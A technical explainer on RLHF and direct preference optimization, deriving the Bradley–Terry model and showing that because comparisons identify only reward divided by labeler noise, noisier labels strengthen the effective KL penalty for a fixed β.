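# Reward scale, labeler noise and the KL coefficient in preference-based training

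## From pairwise comparisons to a tuned language model

Preference-based training methods adjust a language model using human judgments about which of two responses is better. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but does not make it answer questions usefully. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and scraps of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, whose further training included human preferences, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

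The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, merges the last two steps. Both methods balance the human judgments against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the developer sets the strength of that penalty with a number called the KL coefficient, or β (beta). How much a given β restrains the model depends on the size of the rewards.

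### Collecting comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the instruction-following model produces two responses to the same prompt and a labeler picks the better one. The dataset contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not how much better the labeler thought the preferred response was.

Labelers sometimes rank several responses at once, and developers often convert these rankings into pairs (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs per opening, which made 150,000 comparisons. A sentiment classifier stood in for the human labelers. The rejected response can come from the same model as the preferred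 one, an earlier version of that model, a human writer or a generator built to produce bad answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, points out that the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

The labels are opinions that people form under instructions and time pressure, often about ambiguous material. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Any method that learns from such data therefore needs a model of choice that allows for inconsistent labels.

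### The Bradley–Terry model

Most preference-based training uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response y to a prompt a number, the true reward r∗(y), which stands for the value that labelers perceive with some error. The probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r∗(A)) / [exp(r∗(A)) + exp(r∗(B))] = σ(r∗(A) − r∗(B)),

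where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives just over 99%.

The sigmoid follows from an assumption about the labeler's errors. Suppose the labeler perceives r∗(A) + ε_A for response A and r∗(B) + ε_B for response B, and picks the response with the larger value. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a long right tail. The probability that an error is at most t is then exp(−exp(−t)).

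Write d for the gap r∗(A) − r∗(B). Response A wins when ε_B is at most ε_A + d. If ε_A happens to equal t, the probability of that is exp(−exp(−t)·exp(−d)). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density exp(−t)·exp(−exp(−t)):

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)·[1 + exp(−d)]) dt.

The substitution u = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−u·[1 + exp(−d)]) over u from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)), or σ(d). The difference between two Gumbel errors therefore has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid.

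Economists call this construction a random utility model. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, is a classic reference for it, and Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, gives the example of choosing between means of transport. Much of the Gumbel's appeal is convenience, since the largest of several independent Gumbel utilities with the same spread is itself Gumbel. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, uses this property to extend the two-way formula to any number of alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that Gaussian errors lead to a different formula, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The two formulas give curves of much the same shape. Pairwise choices cannot fully confirm the Gumbel assumption, because the difference between two errors would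 have exactly the same distribution if the long tail pointed left instead of right.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the learned reward r̂(y), for each response. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the rewards under which the labelers' actual choices are most probable. For each comparison, training minimizes the loss

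−log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it is lower by 2. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose that labelers choose A over B a fraction p of the time, and let d now stand for the fitted reward gap between the two. The average loss on this pair is −p·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·log σ(−d), and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(d) = p, so the fitted gap converges to d = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the labelers' choices. The gap is about 1 if 73% of choices go to A and about 2.9 if 95% do.

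This assumes that one set of rewards can fit all the pairs at once, which is not always true. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a counterexample in which labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds. Each comparison requires a reward gap of log 2, but the three gaps must add up to zero around the cycle. Pooling labels from people with different tastes can produce such cycles, and the fitted reward is then a compromise among the comparisons.

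Even when the model is exactly right, comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt's responses only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the rewards to average zero, which fixes the constant by convention.

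In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Columbia University's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* gives the example of two people who have identical options for getting to work, one of whom walks while the other drives. Their choices identify which option each person prefers, but observing more of their choices would never show which of them is happier with the commute. Likewise, the Bradley–Terry model as written above identifies the gaps in reward between responses to the same prompt, but not the overall level of reward.

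### The KL penalty and its solution

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy gives the probability π(y) of each response y to a given prompt. The model before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref.

If developers maximized the learned reward alone, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to prevent this. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, and a model that collapses onto a few high-scoring answers loses its variety. The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

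KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the tuned policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

The KL-regularized objective is to maximize, averaged over prompts,

(expected r̂ under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

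The coefficient β is the minimum gain in reward that makes an additional nat of divergence worthwhile. At β = 0.1, each additional nat must raise the reward by at least 0.1.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization, for each prompt, of the average under π of

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r̂(y)/β.

Now define a new policy, π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms shows that log π_ref(y) + r̂(y)/β equals log π_β(y) + log Z. The quantity to minimize is therefore KL(π ‖ π_β) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and by Gibbs' inequality a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is π_β itself:

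**π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β).**

Preference training thus reweights the responses that the reference policy already gives. For any two responses, the tuned odds equal the reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward, but this does no harm, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

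In practice the formula describes a target, because the derivation lets π be any distribution, while a real network can represent only some distributions and reinforcement learning only brings it closer to the optimum. Notation also varies, so a setting copied from one paper may mean something different in another. Halpern and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so a larger β moves the model further from the reference. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the same coefficient as here but call it τ in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

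### Direct preference optimization

The closed form is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r̂(y) = β · log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and one can compute that reward from the policy's probabilities, except for the term in Z. That term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on that difference.

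Let π be the policy in training. Its log-ratio gap on a comparison is

Δ = log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)],

which measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The reward difference is then βΔ. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

**−log σ(βΔ).**

Developers can minimize this on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward model or new responses sampled during training. In principle, this produces the same policy that RLHF aims for, as Calandriello and colleagues also note. The equivalence holds at the exact optimum, and Rafailov and colleagues' proof requires a reference policy that gives every response some probability.

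The coefficient β is now part of the loss, where it also affects how quickly the loss changes with Δ. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. Those two values produce very different policies from the same labels. If labelers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the fitted reward gap is 1 and the loss is lowest where βΔ = 1. With β = 0.5, Δ is 2, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 7. With β = 0.1, Δ is 10 and the factor is again about 22,000.

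All of these figures assume, as the Gumbel derivation did, that the errors have a standard size. Dong and colleagues include a noise parameter but set it to 1 "for simplicity", whereas *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise scale vary from prompt to prompt. The closed-form policy depends on the reward only through r̂/β, so a β of 0.1 is a weak restraint if typical reward gaps are around 1 and a strong one if they are around 0.01.

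## Why comparisons reveal only the ratio of reward to noise

The Bradley–Terry derivation assumed that every labeler's errors have the same typical size. In practice, someone comparing two summaries in ten seconds will probably make larger errors than someone who has read the source document, so a realistic model needs a second quantity for the size of the errors.

### Adding a noise scale

Multiply every error by a positive number s, the noise scale. The labeler now perceives r∗(A) + s·ε_A and r∗(B) + s·ε_B, and picks the response with the larger value. Dividing both values by s does not change which is larger, so the choice is the same as if the rewards were r∗(A)/s and r∗(B)/s and the errors had their standard size. The earlier formula therefore applies with the gap divided by s:

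**P(A preferred to B) = σ([r∗(A) − r∗(B)]/s).**

When s is small, the labeler almost always picks the better response. As s grows, the choices become close to random. Many papers call s a temperature, and some use its reciprocal, the inverse temperature, which is larger when there is less noise.

Multiplying both r∗ and s by any positive number c leaves the probability of every label unchanged, because the gap and the noise scale are both multiplied by c, which cancels. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels, so it is unchanged too. More labels therefore cannot distinguish (r∗, s) from (c·r∗, c·s), whether labelers repeat old pairs or judge new ones, even if a developer chooses the new pairs based on earlier answers. A prior belief about s would produce a definite estimate, but any preference between (r∗, s) and (c·r∗, c·s) would come from the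 prior, because the data would never shift their relative odds.

Comparisons determine the reward and noise scale only up to this scaling and a constant for each prompt. Suppose that another reward r′ and noise scale s′ predict the same choices. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, each reward gap divided by the noise scale must be the same under both, so r′ equals (s′/s)·r∗ plus a constant for each prompt. Comparisons thus identify the gaps in r∗/s, but neither r∗ nor s separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends asking labelers to compare responses to different prompts, because the reward gaps are then larger on average. Such comparisons would also require the constants to be equal across the compared prompts, but c would still cancel.

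The Fisher information in each label also shows that comparisons reveal only the ratio of reward to noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models labelers' limited attention by multiplying the reward gap d by an attention factor a, which plays the role of 1/s. If p is the probability of choosing A, the Fisher information that one label carries about (a, d) is p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (d², ad) and (ad, a²). The determinant of this matrix is zero, and raising a by a small percentage while lowering d by the same percentage leaves the likelihood unchanged to first order. A thousand labels on the same pair multiply the matrix by a thousand, so its determinant is still zero.

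### A worked example

Suppose labelers pick the better of two responses 90% of the time when the noise scale s is 1. The odds are 9 to 1, so the reward gap between the responses is log 9, or 2.197. Doubling s to 2 reduces the ratio of gap to noise to 1.099, which lowers the odds to 3 to 1 and the rate to 75%. Halving the gap while keeping s at 1 also gives 75%. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use these percentages in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* to explain the effect of doubling the temperature.

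| Gap in r∗ | Noise scale s | Gap divided by s | Better response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.197 | 1 | 2.197 | 90% |
| 4.394 | 2 | 2.197 | 90% |
| 21.97 | 10 | 2.197 | 90% |
| 2.197 | 2 | 1.099 | 75% |
| 1.099 | 1 | 1.099 | 75% |

A developer who sees 75% agreement can't tell whether careless labelers faced a clear difference or careful labelers faced a small one. Looking at many pairs doesn't help, because doubling the noise scale s has exactly the same effect as halving every reward gap. Either change replaces the odds on every pair with their square root, so 99% agreement falls to about 91% and 60% falls to about 55%.

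Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated their labelers, so they could vary the noise while holding the true reward fixed. This isn't possible with human labelers, because their true reward is unknown. They specified the reward for a small grid-world task and generated preferences from it at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 did not affect their method's performance, but doubling it made performance worse.

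### Setting s to 1

Developers train reward models with the loss from the previous section, which omits s and so in effect sets the noise scale to 1. With unlimited data, the learned reward r̂ converges to r∗/s, up to a constant for each prompt. The unit of r̂ is therefore the labelers' noise scale, so a gap of 2 in r̂ means that the two responses differ in r∗ by 2s.

Other models of comparison make the same kind of choice. Sun and colleagues point out that the standard deviation of the errors in Thurstone's Gaussian model can be absorbed into the rewards, just as the Gumbel noise scale can. If the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 1, a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.28. Chess Elo ratings use larger numbers. On the common logistic version, a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1, so the noise scale is about 174 points and a 90% favorite leads by 382.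 The gaps of 1.28, 2.197 and 382 all describe the same 90% preference.

One can also fix the unit of reward and estimate the noise. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use a person's choices to infer how much weight that person gives to each of several measures of quality, such as the 29 they use for summaries of radiology reports. Their likelihood depends only on the weights divided by a temperature, so they require the weights to sum to 1, which makes the temperature identifiable. They also rescale the differences in quality so that none exceeds 1 in size. Fixing the temperature at 1 as well would confine every choice probability to between 27% and 73%, so they estimate it instead. The estimate still depends on the convention that the weights sum to 1. Someone who cared twice as much about every measure, and made errors of the same size, would get the same weights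 and half the temperature.

### When the noise scale is given

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a result that at first seems to contradict this. They study sequential decision problems, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward at each step. A trajectory is a sequence of these steps, and its return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted. For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged, even with unlimited samples.

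Theorem 3.8 concerns noisy comparisons between fragments of trajectories, where labelers follow the Bradley–Terry rule. These comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. Only the rewards of impossible steps remain free, so nobody can double the reward function without changing the data. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If labelers prefer the single step with probability p, its reward is

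R = s · log(p/(1 − p)).

Unlimited data would reveal p, but the formula also requires s. Skalse and colleagues define the comparisons "given" an inverse temperature, so the theorem assumes that the noise scale is known. Using s = 2 instead of s = 1 in the formula would double the rewards, and both reward functions would fit the comparisons perfectly, each with its own value of s.

The empty fragment has zero return, which also explains why no additive constant is left over. Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons of complete trajectories, which have no such zero point, so adding the same constant to every return leaves the comparisons unchanged. Preference data for language models also lack a zero point, so a separate constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt.

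The result is different for labelers who never make mistakes (Theorem 3.10). Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which fragment has the higher return, so noiseless comparisons can't determine the scale of the rewards. What else they leave undetermined depends on the environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the first action twice gives exactly the same return as taking the second once. That tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their common scale undetermined. In another example, the comparisons are consistent with any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

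The temperature is part of a behavioral model, an assumption about how a person's choices depend on what they value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning the reward and the behavioral model together from a single stream of data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple joint explanations will always face degenerate solutions that fit the behavior but get the values wrong. The problem with s is much milder, since only one number is missing and the ranking of responses can still be recovered.

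### How noise can measure a gap

Comparisons reveal the size of a reward gap only when labelers make mistakes. A labeler who never errs and prefers A to B picks A every time, whether A is slightly better or far better, so the choices reveal only the order. A noisy labeler might pick A 60% of the time when the gap is small and 95% of the time when it is large. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the gap, but only as a multiple of the noise.

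This works only if the mistakes depend on the gap in a known way. If labelers instead press the wrong button 10% of the time whatever the gap, they pick the better response 90% of the time on every pair, and the frequencies again reveal only the order of the responses. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how large the gaps are.

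Even when labelers' mistakes do depend on the reward gap, the estimated gaps depend on the assumed error distribution. Take three pairs on which labelers pick the better response 75%, 90% and 99% of the time. With Gumbel errors, the second gap is 2 times the first and the third is 4.2 times the first. With Gaussian errors, the multiples are 1.9 and 3.4. Changing the unit of reward cannot remove this difference, because it rescales every gap by the same factor. The difference is largest for lopsided preferences, where a few stray labels can also shift the estimate a lot.

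Choices between gambles can also measure reward gaps, and this method doesn't require noise. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If the person maximizes expected reward, B's reward is 70% of the way from C's to A's. Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic result on such preferences to trajectories. Choices between gambles determine returns up to an added constant and a positive multiple, so they fix the ratios between gaps but not the unit.

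### Uses of reward that ignore its scale

For many purposes the missing unit makes no difference. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change how responses rank by reward. It therefore does not change the result of best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. It also does not change which policies maximize expected reward when there is no penalty. Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues describes all the changes to a reward function that preserve its optimal policies, and multiplication by a positive number is one of them.

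Sun and colleagues go further, arguing that a reward model only needs order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true reward would. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward is therefore enough. They treat the Bradley–Terry model as optional and propose an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups, judging the reward models by best-of-n sampling, partly because training a separate policy for each set-up would have been impractical. Best-of-n is a fair test of ranking, but it cannot show whether a reward model that ranks responses correctly has the wrong scale.

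Knowing only the order of rewards is also not enough to choose between uncertain outcomes. If C, B and A have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, an even chance of A or C is worth 1.5, which is more than B. Raising B's reward to 2 keeps the order but makes B better than the gamble. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number would not change which option is better. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons can be insufficient for computing an optimal policy in a random environment.

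Although ranking ignores the scale of the reward, learning the ranking still depends on the noise. Xing shows that the number of labels needed to decide which of two responses is better is proportional to s²/δ², where δ is the difference between their rewards, so doubling the noise s requires four times the labels. Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels will also mostly agree with the true order, but the proof requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. In their example, rewards for a prompt's responses follow a Gaussian distribution, and label quality depends on the standard deviation of those rewards (the reward spread) divided by s. When the spread equals s, labelers choose the better response about 67% of the time. When it is about 3.2 times s, they choose it 84% of the time, and even then no model could reach the agreement that the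 proof requires. Better labelers and more varied responses have the same effect on the labels because only the ratio of reward spread to noise matters.

### When the unit starts to matter

If setting s to 1 only chooses a unit, like measuring a table in inches, it is harmless for every scale-free use described above. Xing makes a similar point about an attention factor that is the same for every comparison, saying that it "merely rescales" the reward. That is correct for Xing's question there, which is whether any single reward function can reproduce the labelers' choices.

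The objection fails when the learned reward is added to a quantity with its own unit. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a person writes an imperfect reward function by hand, and the method learns a correction from preferences and adds it to that function. Suppose that outcome A is truly worth 4, outcome B is worth 3, and doing nothing is worth 0. The handwritten function gets B right but values A at 6. When labelers with a noise scale of 2 compare A with doing nothing, they choose as labelers with a noise scale of 1 would if the gap were 2 instead of 4. If we ignore the extra terms that the method uses to limit its corrections, fitting those choices with s = 1 lowers A from 6 to 2. B keeps its handwritten value of 3, so it now ranks above A. If the learned reward were used alone, halving all its values would change no decision. This scale mismatch may have contributed to the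 weaker results at double the temperature, but noisier labels also carry less information, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Regularized training deliberately adds another term to the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider policies that maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Their Theorem 3.3 lists the changes to the reward function that leave such a policy unchanged when the weight on the bonus is fixed. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is not one of them. Doubling the rewards makes the bonus relatively less important, so the policy becomes less random. Such scaling is also not on the theorem's list for Boltzmann-rational policies, which choose better actions with exponentially higher probability.

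The same reasoning applies to the KL penalty, which includes entropy regularization as a special case. When the reference policy gives all N responses equal probability, the KL divergence from it equals log N minus the entropy. For any reference policy, doubling every reward changes the tuned odds between two responses with different rewards, unless β is doubled too. Labeler noise affects a given policy's learned reward but not its KL divergence, so it also affects how strongly a fixed β restrains the model.

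### Comparing two groups of labelers

The value of s depends on the unit of r∗, so "these labelers have a noise scale of 2" means nothing until someone fixes that unit. This makes s unlike reaction time, a trait that one could measure on its own. With only comparisons from a single group of labelers, one can always choose the unit so that s equals 1.

Claims about noise become testable when two groups judge the same pairs and share the same r∗, in the same unit. If their noise scales are s₁ and s₂, the second group's log-odds on every pair should equal the first group's multiplied by s₁/s₂. For example, if the second group is twice as noisy, plotting its log-odds against the first group's gives a straight line through the origin with a slope of one half. Under the shared-reward assumption, the ratio s₁/s₂ is identified, though neither scale is identified on its own. Economists have long tested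 such ratios when combining datasets. If the points depart from the line by more than sampling error, the two groups do not share one r∗ with a single noise scale each.

A straight line would not prove that the second group was noisier, because a group with the same noise that cared half as much about every difference would produce the same line. The comparisons alone cannot justify the assumption that both groups share r∗. That assumption is easier to defend when a developer randomly assigns labelers from one pool to two time limits than when the groups come from different companies and follow different instructions. Even with random assignment, a short time limit might change which qualities people notice as well as how consistently they judge them.

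## How labeler noise changes the strength of the KL penalty

With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward r̂ equals r∗/s plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels in the tuned policy. Substituting r∗/s into the closed-form solution gives

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r∗(y)/(βs)).

The KL coefficient β and the noise scale s appear only as a product, the effective KL coefficient κ (kappa):

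**κ = β · s.**

A developer who trains on labels with noise scale s and sets the coefficient to β gets the same policy as someone who could see the true reward and set the coefficient to κ = βs. Substituting r∗/s for r̂ in the training objective gives (expected r∗)/s − β·KL. Multiplying by s does not change which policy is best, and gives (expected r∗) − βs·KL. So κ is the minimum gain in true reward that makes an additional nat of divergence worthwhile. Doubling the labelers' noise doubles this minimum, even if the developer keeps β the same.

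DPO behaves the same way. Its loss is lowest when β times the log-ratio gap Δ equals the learned reward gap, so Δ converges to the true reward gap divided by κ.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the same relation in the form β = λ/s_a, where λ is the KL penalty per nat, called κ here, and s_a is the noise scale. If λ stays fixed, less noise means a larger β. In practice, developers choose β directly, so β stays fixed and κ changes with the noise.

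Anything else that shrinks the reward also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers a single model that serves users with different priorities, so each objective counts only with some average weight μ. At the same β, this model faces a stronger penalty relative to a given objective than a model that pursues that objective at full weight. The paper corrects for this by multiplying β by μ, which is exact only for a policy that ignores which priorities a user has stated. A weight of one half has the same effect on κ as a noise scale of 2.

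### Three responses and two groups of labelers

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the developer sets β to 0.5.

Labelers in one group have a noise scale of 1. They pick the best response over the worst 88% of the time, and the better of two neighboring responses 73% of the time. The learned rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing these rewards by a β of 0.5 gives exponents of 4, 2 and 0, so the policy weights the responses in the ratio 54.6 to 7.4 to 1.

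Another group of labelers has the same true rewards but a noise scale of 2. They pick the best response over the worst 73% of the time, and the better of two responses next to each other in the ranking 62% of the time. The learned rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1. With enough labels, a developer would learn the same ranking from either group, but the two policies differ a lot.

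| Noise scale s | β | κ | Probability of best, middle and worst response | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.66 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.08 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.66 | 1.85 |

The worst response is more than five times as likely with noisier labelers. As the labeler noise s grows further, the policy approaches the reference policy, whose average true reward is 1. Halving β for the group with s = 2 restores the original policy exactly.

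The table also shows how κ sets the true reward that each extra nat of divergence must add to be worthwhile. Moving from the policy in the second row to the one in the first adds 0.39 nats of divergence and 0.28 of true reward, or about 0.7 of reward per nat. The move is worthwhile when κ is 0.5 but not when it is 1.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. In DPO, β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small β slows learning. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on a public preference dataset, using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The divergence from the reference was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, peaked at about 1.0 near β = 0.0025, and fell to 0.01 at β = 0.3. Lowering β therefore increased the divergence only until β reached about 0.0025, and below that the model learned too slowly to move as far. Adaptive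 optimizers, which most developers use, largely hide this effect for β between 0.01 and 0.2. A developer who lowers β to compensate for noise may still need to check the learning rate.

### The argument that noisy labels warrant caution

A developer might welcome a KL penalty that gets stronger as labels get noisier, because it seems sensible to trust unreliable labelers less and stay closer to the model from before preference training. Some steps in this argument are weaker than others.

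A common reason for the KL penalty is that the learned reward contains errors, especially for responses unlike those that labelers compared. Calandriello and colleagues warn that training on a fixed dataset can produce a policy that chooses bad responses outside the data, where the loss doesn't measure their quality. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a developer may need to keep the trained policy close to one known to be safe.

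It is also true that noisier labels make these errors larger. If labelers judge a pair n times and choose one response with probability p, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), in units of the noise scale. For the best and worst responses in the example, with 100 labels, the standard error in units of true reward is 0.31 for the labelers with s = 1 and 0.45 for those with s = 2.

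According to this argument, larger errors in the learned reward call for a stronger KL penalty. Training raises the probability of responses with high learned rewards, and some of those rewards are high only because of error. With more error, the tuned model will more often produce responses whose rewards are mistakenly high.

All of this supports some extra caution when labels are noisy. But the argument for leaving β unchanged also requires that dividing the reward by s add about the right amount of caution, and it fails on that point.

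### Why the extra restraint is the wrong kind

Caution about estimation error should fade as labels accumulate, but more labels don't remove the effect of labeler noise on the policy. With s = 2, going from 100 labels to 10,000 cuts the standard error in the example from 0.45 to 0.045. The learned gap between the best and worst responses still converges to 1, half the true gap, and the policy's probabilities still converge to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

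A correction designed for estimation error weakens as labels accumulate. Suppose the developer knew that s was 2 and believed, before seeing any labels, that the true gap followed a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A Bayesian estimate would then multiply the measured gap by roughly 0.83 after 100 labels and by 0.998 after 10,000, while the factor 1/s would stay at 0.5.

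With very few labels, a fixed β can even regularize too little. If five labelers with s = 1 judge two neighboring responses, they all pick the better one about 21% of the time. Taken alone, such a unanimous pair has no finite maximum-likelihood gap, and the DPO loss on it keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever the value of β. Calandriello and colleagues mention earlier work which found that DPO can regularize too little and converge to deterministic choices. The noise scale doesn't prevent this, though in a real network the damage is limited because pairs share parameters and training eventually stops.

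Labeler noise is also a poor guide to systematic error. If labelers consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, their choices are predictable, so s is small, the learned rewards are large and the KL penalty is weak. A group with sounder but less consistent judgment would produce a model that stays closer to the reference model. More labels wouldn't fix the first group's mistake, so a penalty that stayed strong as labels were added would be useful, but the factor 1/s weakens it.

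One argument for a stronger KL penalty when labels are noisy is that labelers tend to be noisy on difficult tasks, where reward models may generalize badly however many labels they have. This may well be right, but it is an empirical claim about particular tasks, and it does not explain why doubling the noise should exactly double the strength of the penalty. A developer who accepts this argument can choose a larger β on purpose.

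A better defense of a fixed β is that comparisons do not identify s. The choices of the group with s = 2 would look the same if its noise scale were 1 and the true rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0. In that case κ would be 0.5, and the policy in the second row of the table would be correct for a developer who values a nat at 0.5, because there is less to gain by leaving the reference. The same restraint is therefore appropriate if the responses differ little in true reward, but excessive if they differ a lot and the labelers are careless. Whether the dependence on noise is a fault also depends on what β is meant to represent, and researchers have given at least three answers.

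### Beta as a design setting

Many developers treat β as a setting to adjust. Halpern and colleagues, for example, call it a control parameter for how far the policy drifts from its starting point. On this view, the right β is whichever value gives the best results, so developers train several models with different values, evaluate them and keep the best one.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require knowing s. Suppose that independent evaluators compare models trained on the labels with s = 1 and like the one with β = 0.5 best. Since the policy depends only on κ, the same search on the labels with s = 2 would, with enough data, select β = 0.25 and produce the same policy. The evaluators will make errors too, but they only need to judge which model is better, so noisier evaluators make the search slower without changing the answer it approaches.

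Developers can choose β by comparing trained models only if the evaluation is independent of the training objective. If they score each model by its learned reward alone, the model with the smallest β will always score highest when all are trained to their optimum. If they score each model by its learned reward minus β times the divergence, each is already optimal for its own β, so they cannot use the scores to choose between settings in a principled way.

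The DPO loss is no better a guide, because it depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02, adjusting the learning rates to compensate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses, differed by about 14 percentage points.

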